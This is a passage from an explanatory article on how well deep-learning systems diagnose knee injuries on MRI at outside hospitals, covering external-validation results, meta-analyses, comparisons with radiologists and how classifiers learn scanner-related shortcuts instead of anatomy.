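| ACL tear | 76%, 97% | 91%, 93% |
| Meniscal tear | 71%, 74% | 82%, 88% |
| Any abnormality | 88%, 71% | 91%, 84% |

MRNet missed 14 of the 58 ACL tears, and the average radiologist missed between five and six. Of the differences in the table, only the radiologists' higher sensitivity for ACL tears and higher specificity for meniscal tears remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. MRNet could miss this many ACL tears despite an AUC of 0.965 because 0.5 was a strict threshold for this network.

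For the external test, the researchers used 917 examinations that a team at the Clinical Hospital Centre in Rijeka, Croatia, had made public. All came from one 1.5 T Siemens scanner, and each contained only a sagittal proton-density sequence. (The MRNet paper's abstract calls these images T1-weighted, but its methods section and Mercurio and colleagues describe them as proton density.) Bien and colleagues could therefore test only MRNet's sagittal ACL network, which had been trained on T2 images. It reached an AUC of 0.824 (0.757 to 0.892) on 183 of the Croatian examinations. The researchers then trained a network of the same design on the other Croatian examinations, and it reached 0.911 (0.864 to 0.958) on the same 183.

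The fall from 0.965 to 0.824 overstates the effect of moving to another hospital, because the Stanford figure combines three planes and the Croatian one uses a single plane. Comparing 0.824 with the locally trained network's 0.911 is fairer, because both networks had the same design and were tested on the same plane and the same knees. When an injured knee was paired with an uninjured one, the imported network gave the uninjured knee the higher injury score about 18% of the time, and the locally trained network did so about 9% of the time.

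The second network also started from the ImageNet weights, so it used nothing MRNet had learned at Stanford. Training on about 550 local examinations (60% of the 917) produced a better classifier for Rijeka than training on 1,130 from California. Some of that advantage may come from learning the local labels. The Stanford specialists counted a sprain as intact and a tear of less than half the fibres as a tear. The Croatian labels came from radiologists' reports, which classed ligaments as uninjured, partially injured or completely ruptured.

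### Does more training data solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for a network that fails because it was trained on only one hospital's images is to train it on images from many hospitals. A team largely from the imaging company Incepto Medical trained an ACL detector on 19,765 examinations of 17,738 patients, from scanners of different makes and field strengths. A language-processing program extracted the labels from the reports, and 15% of the examinations showed a partial or complete rupture. On the team's own data, the detector reached an AUC of 0.939, with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

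In 2022 the team reported an AUC of 0.962 (0.930 to 0.988) on the public Stanford data and 0.922 (0.875 to 0.962) on the Croatian data, in each case after retraining the detector on that collection. These figures show what a hospital might achieve if it could retrain the product on several hundred of its own labelled examinations. They don't show whether the detector would stay accurate at a new hospital without retraining.

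Bien and colleagues had already reached 0.911 in Croatia with a network trained only on Croatian knee examinations. The intervals around 0.911 and 0.922 overlap almost completely, although the two test samples may not have been identical. When training includes local examinations, any benefit from adding the other 19,765 seems too small for a test of this size to detect. They might help much more when no local examinations are available, but only a test without retraining can show that.

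Sensitivity also depends on the chosen threshold. The retrained detector found only 68% of the injured ligaments in the Croatian data, at 93% specificity, compared with 85% in the Stanford data, at 89% specificity. At that setting, it would miss almost a third of ACL injuries at a hospital with patients like Rijeka's, despite an AUC above 0.92.

The team had a commercial interest in the outcome. Of the ten people who declared their interests, seven had ties to Incepto Medical: four employees, the founder and chief medical officer, a consultant and a former intern. That doesn't make the figures wrong. Both outside collections are public, so an independent group with access to the detector could run the missing test on them.

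### The same model before and after retraining

*One-stop detection of anterior cruciate ligament injuries on magnetic resonance imaging* reports both results for three outside collections. The model was trained on 1,589 knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project that follows people aged 45 to 79 who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The images all came from four identical 3 T Siemens scanners, and only 9% of the knees had a torn ACL. The model finds the ligament, crops the image around it and grades it as intact, partially torn or completely torn. In cross-validation on the American data, it recognised 94% of intact ligaments, 83% of partial tears and 93% of complete tears.

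The outside collections were the 917 examinations from Rijeka, 336 from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, and the public Stanford examinations, which record only whether the ACL is torn. The table shows the share of each group that the model graded correctly.

| Collection | True state of the ACL | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Intact | 81% | 96% |
| Stanford | Torn | 75% | 94% |
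| Rijeka | Intact | 91% | 87% |
| Rijeka | Partial tear | 35% | 63% |
| Rijeka | Complete tear | 55% | 72% |
| Guangzhou | Intact | 77% | 80% |
| Guangzhou | Partial tear | 57% | 80% |
| Guangzhou | Complete tear | 19% | 86% |

The drop from 93% to 19% for complete tears is the most striking result, although the interval around the 19% runs from 0% to 50%. The model still classified 79% of torn ligaments in Guangzhou as something other than intact, so it must have graded many complete tears as partial. That error does less harm in a system that only flags possible tears than in one that helps a surgeon plan treatment.

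Overall accuracy can hide missed injuries, as the Croatian rows show. Retraining raised the model's accuracy in telling intact from injured ligaments only from 85% to 87%, but it raised the share of injured ligaments the model recognised from 67% to 86%. The missed injuries had little effect on overall accuracy because three-quarters of the Croatian ligaments are intact.

Accuracy still differed between hospitals after retraining. In Rijeka, the model recognised only 63% of partial tears. The images there came from a single 1.5 T scanner, and the labels came partly from routine reports. Either the scanner or the labels could limit how well any model performs there.

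### A nine-condition system that lost accuracy

The developers of a newer and broader system tested it at two outside sites without retraining it. The Smart Lab at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) carried out the work with a hospital of Southern Medical University and partner hospitals in southern China, and summarises it in *Multi-task Deep Learning System Enhances Integrated Non-invasive MRI Diagnosis*. The full study, published in *eClinicalMedicine* in 2025, covers nine conditions and 14,962 examinations from 13,419 patients.

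The system uses fat-suppressed proton-density images in all three planes. One network locates the menisci and crops the images around them, others extract features from each plane, and a final stage combines these features. An attention module focuses the analysis on small areas that help separate the classes.

| Test set | Mean AUC: meniscal tear, cartilage defect, ACL tear | Mean AUC: six other conditions | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
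|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.898 | 0.815 | 73% to 96% |
| First external | 0.852 | 0.744 | 63% to 89% |
| Second external | 0.812 | 0.774 | 66% to 84% |

The six other conditions are injuries to the posterior cruciate ligament, the two collateral ligaments and the fat pad below the kneecap, a thickened fold of the joint lining (synovial plica), and cysts. For the three major conditions, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 10% in internal testing to 19% at the second outside site. The training set was large and the hospitals were all in one region of one country, so neither a shortage of examples nor a move to another continent explains the drop in accuracy.

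The developers also compared the system with radiologists and found its accuracy on the major conditions similar to that of both junior and senior readers. After a break to let them forget the images, the readers reread cases from the first outside site with the system's help. Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity rose for all of them, and reading became about 30 seconds faster per case for juniors and 26 seconds faster for seniors. At the second site, the team randomly assigned readings to be done with or without the system. Accuracy was 4.2% to 8.8% higher with it, and juniors saved 35 seconds per case and seniors 31. The lab says a case often takes five to eight minutes, so the saving is roughly a tenth.

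The readers improved even at the site where the system's AUC for the major conditions was lowest. A less accurate system can still help if it makes different mistakes from its readers. But the reference standard was mostly MRI and its report, with few arthroscopies. If the system has learned the reporting habits in those labels, readers who agree with it score higher even when the label is wrong. The study was also retrospective, which HKUST Smart Lab lists as a limitation, so despite the random assignment it did not test the system on patients whose care was still being decided.

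### Why one result holds and another drops

The Incepto detector and the Chinese nine-condition system differ most in that only the detector was adapted to the outside data before its reported tests, so their results cannot show which would perform better at an unfamiliar hospital. The detector also looked for only one injury, while the nine-condition system's figure averages results for ACL tears with those for meniscal and cartilage damage.

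Similar imaging protocols probably help accuracy hold at other hospitals. Vuskov and colleagues trained their 23-condition model on examinations from the practice in Cologne and tested it without retraining at the university hospital in Aachen. Both sites used the same four types of sequence, though Cologne had one Philips and one Siemens scanner and Aachen had four from Philips. The AUC for ACL tears was 0.89 at both sites, and the average AUC across all 23 conditions was only about 0.04 lower in Aachen. By contrast, MRNet's sagittal network was trained on T2 images but tested on proton-density ones.

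Even with a matching protocol, the AUC for some diagnoses fell in Aachen, from 0.85 to 0.74 for cartilage damage on the shin bone and from 0.85 to 0.73 for a lateral meniscus pushed out of its normal position. Differences between the patients may explain part of the drop, since 53% of the Aachen examinations followed an injury, compared with 26% in Cologne. Differences in labelling may explain another part, because inconsistent labels lower the score of even a good model. Three radiologists who specialised in joints wrote the Cologne reports, while fourteen with varying experience wrote the Aachen ones.

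The mix of injuries can change an AUC without any change in the images or the labels. If a share $w$ of the injured ligaments are completely torn and the rest partially torn, and both are compared with the same uninjured knees, then

$$\text{AUC} = w \times \text{AUC}_{\text{complete}} + (1 - w) \times \text{AUC}_{\text{partial}}.$$

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.98 for complete tears and 0.80 for partial tears at every hospital. Its overall AUC would be 0.94 where 80% of the injured ligaments are completely torn, 0.89 in the Guangzhou collection, where half are, and 0.84 in the Croatian collection, where 24% are. A reader who saw only the overall AUCs would conclude that the model had failed to transfer to Croatia, even though it performed as well on each type of tear there as elsewhere.

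A system may also have a higher AUC at a test hospital than at the training hospital simply because the test hospital sees mostly severe injuries. A comparison of two hospitals usually changes the scanners, protocols, patients and reporting radiologists all at once. To separate these causes, developers need to report results by severity and change one thing at a time, for example by scanning the same volunteers on two machines. Finding out whether the network relied on features of the training hospital's scanner that were absent elsewhere requires separate experiments.

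Small numbers of positive cases add further uncertainty. Vuskov and colleagues give an interval of 0.87 to 0.92 for the Aachen ACL result, but they calculated it from the spread among five trained versions of the model, so it leaves out the effect of chance in which patients were tested. With 52 tears among 458 examinations, a standard approximation for that effect gives about 0.83 to 0.95. The test for prepatellar bursitis, an inflamed pouch of fluid in front of the kneecap, included only two cases, and its interval extends to 1.02, although an AUC cannot exceed 1.

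### What averages over many studies can show

Reviews might seem to offer a way around the limits of single tests. Of the 54 knee studies that Mead and colleagues found up to May 2024, only seven used external data, four of them alongside an internal test and three on its own. The average results hardly differ by type of test:

| Type of test | Studies | Mean AUC | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity |
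|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | 31 | 0.924 | 88% | 90% |
| External only | 3 | 0.926 | 85% | 89% |
| Both | 4 | 0.914 | 84% | 90% |
| Not stated | 15 | 0.905 | 94% | 93% |

These averages cover different systems, so they don't show whether a given system becomes less accurate at another hospital. With only three external-only studies, the choice of injury alone can hide such a loss. In the same review, the average AUC is 0.960 for ACL injuries and 0.893 for meniscal injuries. Suppose the three studies all tested ACL models that would score 0.960 at their original hospitals and lost 0.034 elsewhere. They would average 0.926, slightly more than the internal studies, even though every model had become less accurate.

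Studies with both types of test could in principle answer the question, but their row merges the two results into one average. The reviewers used the best-performing model when a study reported several, which favours studies that tried many versions. They left out any measure that a study did not report, and they calculated unweighted averages, so a small study counted as much as a large one.

The last row is also a reason for caution, because studies that did not state their type of test had the highest sensitivity and specificity. Mead and colleagues report that studies that named no reference standard also outperformed the rest. This is probably because studies with careless reporting also have more of the design flaws that inflate scores.

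### Ligaments, menisci and cartilage

A system's accuracy depends heavily on what it is used to detect. The table compares MRNet's internal results with those of the German model and the averages from the review by Mead and colleagues.

| Finding | MRNet, internal AUC | German model, Cologne | German model, Aachen | Review average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL tear | 0.965 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.960 |
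| Medial meniscal tear | 0.847 (either meniscus) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.893 (either meniscus) |
| Lateral meniscal tear | | 0.84 | 0.77 | |
| Cartilage damage | | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.924 (with osteoarthritis) |

The ACL ranks first in every column. It is a single band in a predictable place, and a complete tear often changes its whole outline. A meniscal tear can be a thin line on two or three slices that may disappear when the software shrinks the images. Disagreement about the labels explains little of the gap between the two. The three Stanford specialists agreed almost as well on meniscal tears (a kappa of 0.745) as on ACL tears (0.800), yet MRNet's AUC was 0.12 lower for the meniscus.

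Partial ACL tears remain hard to identify. Mercurio and colleagues conclude in their review that deep-learning models may miss these tears or confuse them with complete ones, which agrees with the figures from Rijeka. Some of the very high published scores come from studies that left out partial tears. For example, one classifier in the review had an AUC of 0.98, but its developers tested it on 175 complete tears and 175 intact ligaments. Another system in the review had an AUC of 0.89 when scored against arthroscopy.

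Surgical findings are a demanding test for networks that assess the meniscus, too. *Artificial intelligence in orthopedics* describes a fully automatic network that its developers compared with surgical findings and with musculoskeletal radiologists. Its specificity was similar to the radiologists', but its sensitivity was lower. Another network in the article was 80% accurate and tended to misjudge the posterior horn, the rear part of the meniscus.

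Cartilage results are the least consistent. The review's average of 0.924 combines local cartilage damage with osteoarthritis, which also changes the bone and the width of the joint, giving a network more signs to detect. The German model was less accurate at Aachen for cartilage damage in all three locations it assessed. Even at its home hospital in Cologne, the model was of little use for rarer or vaguer findings. Its AUC there was 0.61 for degeneration of the medial meniscus and 0.57 for any disorder of the posterior cruciate ligament, of which the Cologne dataset had only 63 cases. A single accuracy figure for a system that covers 23 conditions would hide these differences.

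### Are they as accurate as radiologists?

Two recent meta-analyses, *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* and *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* (Moraes de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues, 2026), conclude that AI is comparable to radiologists at diagnosing ACL tears. However, pooling studies cannot remove their weaknesses and can introduce new errors.

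One entry in the first of these meta-analyses illustrates both problems. It lists 917 examinations and an accuracy of 86.3% for the test of the Osteoarthritis Initiative model on Chinese patients. The original study had 336 examinations, and without retraining, the model's accuracy in Guangzhou was between 65% and 81%, depending on the grade of tear. The pooled 86.3% must describe the retrained model, so it is weak evidence of how a system that hasn't been retrained compares with a radiologist starting at a new hospital.

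The original comparison with radiologists was less favourable to the model than the paper suggests. A radiologist with ten years' experience and a first-year resident graded ligaments from both collections, and the paper concluded that the model did better. The model recognised more partial tears than either reader on the American images, but on the Chinese images it recognised 71% of complete tears, compared with 95% for the experienced radiologist and 92% for the resident.

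Mercurio and colleagues describe a comparison in which a model for ACL tears had a sensitivity of 96%, close to the 98% of academic musculoskeletal radiologists. Its specificity was significantly lower (93% against 100%), and its performance fell on examinations from outside institutions. Such comparisons also depend on which radiologists take part. In the MRNet study, general radiologists were more sensitive than the system for ACL tears, and specialists would presumably have done even better.

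Velitsikakis, Altsitzioglou and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnosing Knee Lesions*, write that AI systems outperformed radiologists. They report accuracies of 86.7% to 100% for ACL tears and 72.5% to 90% for meniscal tears. The low end of each range is identical to MRNet's accuracy in a 2018 test, where general radiologists averaged higher, at 92.0% for ACL tears and 84.9% for meniscal tears. One of the 14 studies in their review is itself a systematic review, by Mead and colleagues, so the review probably counts some systems twice.

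The better systems are nearly as accurate as radiologists at detecting ACL tears on images like those in their training data. The evidence that they match radiologists is weaker for partial tears, for the meniscus, and at hospitals where developers have not adapted the system.

### The spine and other joints

The knee figures can't be assumed to apply to other joints. Much of the deep-learning work on the spine concerns inflammation rather than injury. *The role of deep learning in diagnostic imaging of spondyloarthropathies* (Omar, Watad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of inflammatory diseases that mainly affect the spine and the sacroiliac joints, which connect the spine to the pelvis. Twelve used MRI. Only four of the 21 had any external validation, and two of those four used X-rays.

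One of the two MRI studies with outside data detected active inflammation of the sacroiliac joints with an AUC as high as 0.98, but its external group had only 47 patients. The other used independent scans from 243 patients. Several of the remaining MRI studies included only 30 to 100 examinations or patients. The reviewers still rated 16 of the 21 studies as having a low risk of bias, but a study can receive that rating even if it tested its system at only one hospital.

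The review gives two sets of results for one sacroiliac model, and the reason they differ applies to any joint. The first set, a sensitivity of 72.5% and a specificity of 93.6%, is probably counted by slice, since the study had 4,746 slices from 296 patients. Counted by patient, the sensitivity is 94.7% and the specificity 69.1%. Each extra slice is another chance of a false alarm, as in knee classifiers that score each slice separately, and the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the patients without inflammation.

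The shoulder poses different problems, because its tendons and cartilage rim have their own shapes and normal variations, and radiographers image them in different planes. HKUST Smart Lab names the shoulder, hip and ankle as the next joints on which to try its method. Each joint will need its own labelled examinations and external tests.

### From research models to finished products

Almost all of this evidence comes from old scans. Mead and colleagues classed 51 of their 54 studies as retrospective and reported that none of the models had gained regulatory approval. A hospital choosing a commercial system therefore cannot assume that the product will match these averages. The version on sale may have been trained on far more data than the published one, or may use a different threshold.

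A prospective test fixes the system and its threshold first, then applies both to patients as they arrive. It includes the examinations that researchers tend to drop, such as those with movement blur, metal implants or a missing sequence. *One-stop detection of anterior cruciate ligament injuries*, for example, excluded 153 of its initial 489 cases from Guangzhou. Bien and colleagues deliberately kept noisy images, which makes their internal test more realistic in this respect.

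Who tests a commercial product also matters. If the vendor retrains the system, picks the threshold or selects the cases, the result reflects the vendor's work as much as the software. An independent hospital that tests the installed version on consecutive patients learns what output its own radiologists will receive.

### Whole examinations and selected images

Two systems can have the same reported accuracy even when one does much more of the work. Mercurio and colleagues describe an ACL classifier that receives a single oblique sagittal image, the one on which the ligament appears largest, and someone has to find that image first. MRNet and the German model process whole stacks of slices, including dozens of images that show nothing relevant.

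Suppose a system recognises 90% of tears when a person selects the right slice for it, but finds that slice on its own in only 80% of torn knees and never detects a tear from any other slice. Its sensitivity on whole examinations is then 72%. Manual selection can also reveal the diagnosis, because a person picking an image to illustrate a tear will choose a clear one, whereas a healthy knee has no equally obvious slice to pick.

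This distinction is especially important for general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text, because many people use them by attaching only one or two images. A correct answer about one well-chosen image is weak evidence that the model could have read the whole examination. HealthAgentBench is closer to a radiologist's work because the agent picks the slices itself, but a general model may have been trained on the benchmark's public Stanford images and labels. Outside testers could not easily measure this leakage. Testing on unpublished examinations from a hospital that has never released its data would reduce this risk.

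Specialised foundation models take whole MRI volumes as input, so nobody has to choose images for them. *OrthoDiffusion*, for example, uses three 3D networks, one for each plane, pretrained on 15,948 unlabelled knee scans. Fine-tuning such a model on one hospital's labels could still make it less accurate at other hospitals.

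## Why can a model learn the scanner instead of the injury?

Differences in patients, labels and protocols can lower a model's accuracy at a new hospital. Another possible cause is that the model never properly learned to recognise the injury, because an easier cue gave the right answer often enough in training. If most of the scans of torn ligaments in the training data come from one scanner, a model can do fairly well by recognising that scanner's images.

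A model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the injury. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces shortcuts to confounders, factors linked to both the image and the diagnosis. For example, the department that orders a scan can affect both which machine the patient goes to and how likely the patient is to have a tear. Some cues are easy to see, such as a surgeon's pen marks on skin, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can also exploit subtle differences that people don't notice.

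### What training rewards

In a classifier such as MRNet, the last layer computes a probability $p$ from the features $z_k$ and their weights $w_k$. With a label $y$ of 1 for a torn ligament and 0 for an intact one, the usual measure of error for one knee is

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p - y)\,z_k.$$

The training program uses the expression on the right to change each weight, and nothing in that expression refers to anatomy. A weight grows if its feature tends to be high in knees labelled torn and low in knees labelled intact, whether the feature responds to broken fibres or to the noise texture of a 1.5 T scanner.

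The scanner is often easier to recognise than the injury. Its noise, sharpness and contrast affect every slice, while a tear may occupy a few pixels on two or three of them. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives the example of two manufacturers whose images differ in average brightness. If all the diseased patients were scanned on one manufacturer's machines, a network can get a perfect score on the training set by measuring brightness.

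The factor $(p-y)$ also explains why a reliable shortcut does more harm than a less reliable one. Suppose every torn knee comes from scanner A and every intact knee from scanner B. Once the network recognises the scanner, $p$ is close to $y$ for every knee and the weights almost stop changing, even if the network has not learned what a tear looks like. If some intact knees also come from scanner A, the network keeps making errors on them, which it can reduce only by learning something about the knee.

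### An example with two scanners

Suppose a hospital has two scanners and sends most of its sports injuries to scanner A.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn ACL | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Intact ACL | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
| All examinations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A rule that reports a tear for every knee from scanner A, and for no other, is right about 600 torn and 900 intact knees. Its accuracy is 75%, its sensitivity 86% and its specificity 69%. The rule gives only two scores, so many pairs of knees are tied, and the AUC counts each tie as half. If $a$ is the share of torn knees that come from scanner A and $b$ is the share of intact knees that do, then

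$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2} = \frac{1 + 600/700 - 400/1300}{2} \approx 0.775.$$

At a hospital with one scanner, the rule gives every knee the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. It reports a tear in every patient if the images resemble those from scanner A, and in none if they resemble those from scanner B. If a hospital had the same numbers in reverse, with sports injuries sent to the machine resembling scanner B, the AUC would be 0.225, which is worse than chance.

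A real network would probably use both the scanner and something it had learned about the knee. Suppose it can detect, equally well on both scanners, a sign present in 80% of torn knees and 20% of intact ones.

| Scanner | Sign | Torn | Intact | Chance of a tear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 480 | 80 | 86% |
| A | Absent | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| B | Present | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| B | Absent | 20 | 720 | 3% |

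A network that outputs the chances in the last column is perfectly calibrated for this hospital. Its AUC is 0.89 and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 85%, compared with 0.80 and 80% for the sign alone. But at that threshold it never reports a tear on scanner B, even when it detects the sign, so it misses all 100 tears there.

At a hospital with one scanner, this network's AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.80, even though it detects the sign exactly as well as before. Developers have reported some drops of similar size for knee classifiers, so a moderate drop is compatible with a partial shortcut, but equally with other causes.

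### Why an internal test cannot expose it

The patients in an internal test went to the same two scanners under the same referral habits, so the scanner-only rule scores about 75% on them too. Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage but doesn't remove this shortcut, and a larger test set only makes the misleading score more precise. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes the same pattern for text labels on images, where test results are misleadingly high while the labels are present and the model fails badly when they no longer correlate with the disease.

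The tuning set has the same problem. On it, a version that uses only the sign is 80% accurate and one that also uses the scanner is 85% accurate, so developers who compare them will choose the version with the shortcut.

An external test can reveal the problem only if the link between scanner and injury is different at the other hospital. A second hospital with similar machines and referral habits could confirm the inflated result. Many developers don't run an external test at all. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images.

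Overall scores can also miss a shortcut even when researchers look for one. *Mask of Truth* describes experiments that covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The AUC gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma.

### How the link could arise in joint MRI

The simplest reason is that a hospital may scan its emergency patients, who are more likely to have a fresh ligament tear, on one machine and its outpatients on another. The best-documented example comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that networks could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a hospital's wards or its emergency department. The two groups of patients had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers later discovered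 that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

Protocols can carry the same kind of information. If a site adds oblique slices when an ACL tear is suspected, their presence predicts a tear regardless of how the ligament looks. Developers can leave these slices out, but software that selects images by series name may still include them by mistake.

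A network that keeps each feature's highest value in the stack, as MRNet does, could use the number of slices as a cue. If a feature has a 2% chance of exceeding a certain level on each slice, independently of the other slices, it will do so at least once in 33% of stacks with 20 slices and in 70% of stacks with 60. If patients with a suspected tear get more slices, their pooled features will tend to be higher even when the ligament is intact.

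A network that relied on such cues would largely repeat the referring doctor's suspicion. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) mentions a close parallel in skin photographs, where doctors had circled suspicious lesions in ink or placed a ruler beside them.

Surgical metal is another possible cue. Screws from an earlier ACL reconstruction are easy to recognise because they distort the image around them. They could raise the score for a tear, because they show that the patient once had one, or lower it if the labels count a healthy graft as an intact ligament. In chest X-rays, a network trained to find collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain used to treat them. It may then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

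Movement may have a similar effect. According to the same paper, tremor and dementia can blur brain scans, which makes blur a cue for the disease. A patient with a fresh, painful knee injury may also struggle to keep still.

The link can be strongest when developers take positive and negative cases from different sources. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on chest X-rays pooled in this way. The letters marking the left or right side of the body differed between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and the effect was larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size.

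A milder version occurred when Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained networks to separate people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people using brain MRI, with a separate set of scans for each manufacturer. The research project that supplied the patients had too few healthy people scanned on GE machines (34 healthy scans to 123 patient scans) and Philips machines (33 to 107), so the researchers added scans of healthy people from an Alzheimer's project. Their best network reached 88% accuracy on GE and 82% on Philips, but only 71% on Siemens, for which they needed few borrowed scans.

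Kushol and colleagues suggest that the borrowing may explain this pattern. The network may have learned to tell apart the two research projects as well as the two groups of people. Age could also have helped, because the healthy people in the Alzheimer's project averaged about 75 years old and the Parkinson's patients about 62.

Pooling the public knee collections creates a similar link between collection and injury. The ACL is injured in about 9% of knees in the Osteoarthritis Initiative data, 18% in Stanford's training set and 25% in the Rijeka collection. Ranking knees only by their collection would give an AUC of about 0.63.

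### Do networks use such cues?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a network can identify the scanner from the image, that a diagnostic network relies on that information, and that accuracy falls on unfamiliar scanners. None of them proves the others, and only the second establishes a shortcut.

The clearest evidence of reliance comes from breast MRI. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used scans of more than 900 women with breast cancer from one American university hospital, some made at a field strength of 1.5 T and others at 3 T. They set aside 150 random patients for testing. From the remaining patients, they took slices with a tumour only from 1.5 T scans and slices without one only from 3 T scans, and trained networks to detect whether a slice contained a tumour. They repeated this with other features in place of field strength, and trained networks for comparison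 on data with no such link between a feature and the presence of a tumour. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

| Feature tied to the label | Accuracy on tuning data | Accuracy on unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Field strength (400 training patients) | 99% | 52% |
| Whether the image is upside down | 100% | 52% |
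| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |

With the field-strength link in place, the network was almost perfectly accurate on the tuning data but little better than chance on the test data. It had learned to report a tumour on 1.5 T images and none on 3 T images. Without the link, the same design trained on the same number of patients classified 77% of the test slices correctly, so a shortage of patients cannot explain the failure. A transformer performed similarly, with 99% accuracy on the tuning data and 55% on the test data. The pattern recurred in all ten repetitions with different patients. Won and colleagues consider the 1.5 T and 3 T images indistinguishable by eye, so people could not have found the problem by looking at them.

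The other rows suggest that a link between a feature and the label does little harm if the network cannot easily detect the feature in the image. The planned type of surgery was linked to the label as completely as field strength was, yet test accuracy was close to what it was without any link.

However, the researchers deliberately made the correlation perfect, so the network had almost nothing left to learn once it recognised the field strength. In a hospital where 60% of the patients on one scanner and 10% on another have a tear, learning about the ligament would still improve the network's predictions. The experiment shows that field strength can completely replace the disease as the basis of a prediction, but it does not estimate how far this happens with ordinary clinical data.

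Partial links can cause harm too, according to a study of Alzheimer's disease. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) showed that networks could recognise a person's sex from a brain scan, with F1 scores of about 0.87 to 0.94. The networks could also distinguish Black from White people, though less reliably for the smaller group of Black people. The researchers then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which they had deliberately made the disease more common in one group than in the other, and they reversed this imbalance in the test data.

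Accuracy dropped clearly when the training data linked sex to diagnosis, mostly for people whose combination of the two had been rare in training. The drop was smaller for race, perhaps because the project included too few Black people to create an equally strong imbalance. The test reversed the link between trait and diagnosis, which made the loss larger than it would be at a hospital with no link. Because the cue was a patient trait, the study shows how an uneven mix of cases can mislead a network but does not measure the effect of a scanner.

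To test whether the unbalanced networks used sex, Achara and colleagues ranked brain regions by their influence on those networks and compared the ranking with one from networks trained to recognise sex. The two rankings correlated at 0.59 to 0.85 for one network design and 0.66 to 0.67 for the other. But both rankings used the same baseline, which by itself produces some correlation. In a test that accounted for this, only one of the two sex experiments remained significant.

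### The hip-fracture study of 2019

An older study, of X-rays rather than MRI, examined a link that had arisen in ordinary care, without any manipulation of the training data. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group. From the image alone, their models identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and the manufacturer with 0.98. They predicted less accurately whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent (0.79) and whether the hip was fractured (0.78).

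To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers changed the test set but kept the model the same. For each X-ray with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture that was as similar as possible in other respects.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
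| Also matched for scanner, urgency and other hospital details | 0.52 |

After the fullest matching, the model did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had evidently been predicting fractures from the kind of patient and the part of the hospital. The study matched on the scanner and many other details at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the scanner.

In the same test, a model developed by Gale and colleagues in Australia had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching. The Australian data had fewer details to match, but the model also had advantages. It first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, and it worked at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 299 × 299. It also had twice as many training images, of which 12% showed a fracture, compared with 3% in New York.

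The New York model was also unusually likely to fail in this way. To compare many models quickly, Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray, and trained only a simple formula on those numbers. The ten numbers could have retained little information about a thin fracture line, and the model of scanner predicted eight of them better than anything else the team had recorded. The study is good evidence that hidden shortcuts occur in real hospital data, but it does not show that a well-designed detector will depend on them.

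It also raised a problem for doctors who use such a model. In a hospital where the link is stable, the scanner and the urgency of the order carry information about the patient, and using them makes the prediction more accurate. But a doctor who already knows that the patient fell yesterday may treat the model's score as independent evidence from the image, and so count the fall twice. Combining the image score with facts about the patient as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

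### A recognisable scanner is not proof of a shortcut

Kushol and colleagues measured how well networks can identify an MRI scanner's manufacturer from brain scans. They used four research datasets with scans from GE, Siemens and Philips machines. Average accuracy was above 98% on three datasets and between 93% and 96% on the fourth. The fourth combined scans from 21 centres, which may have made the manufacturers harder to tell apart.

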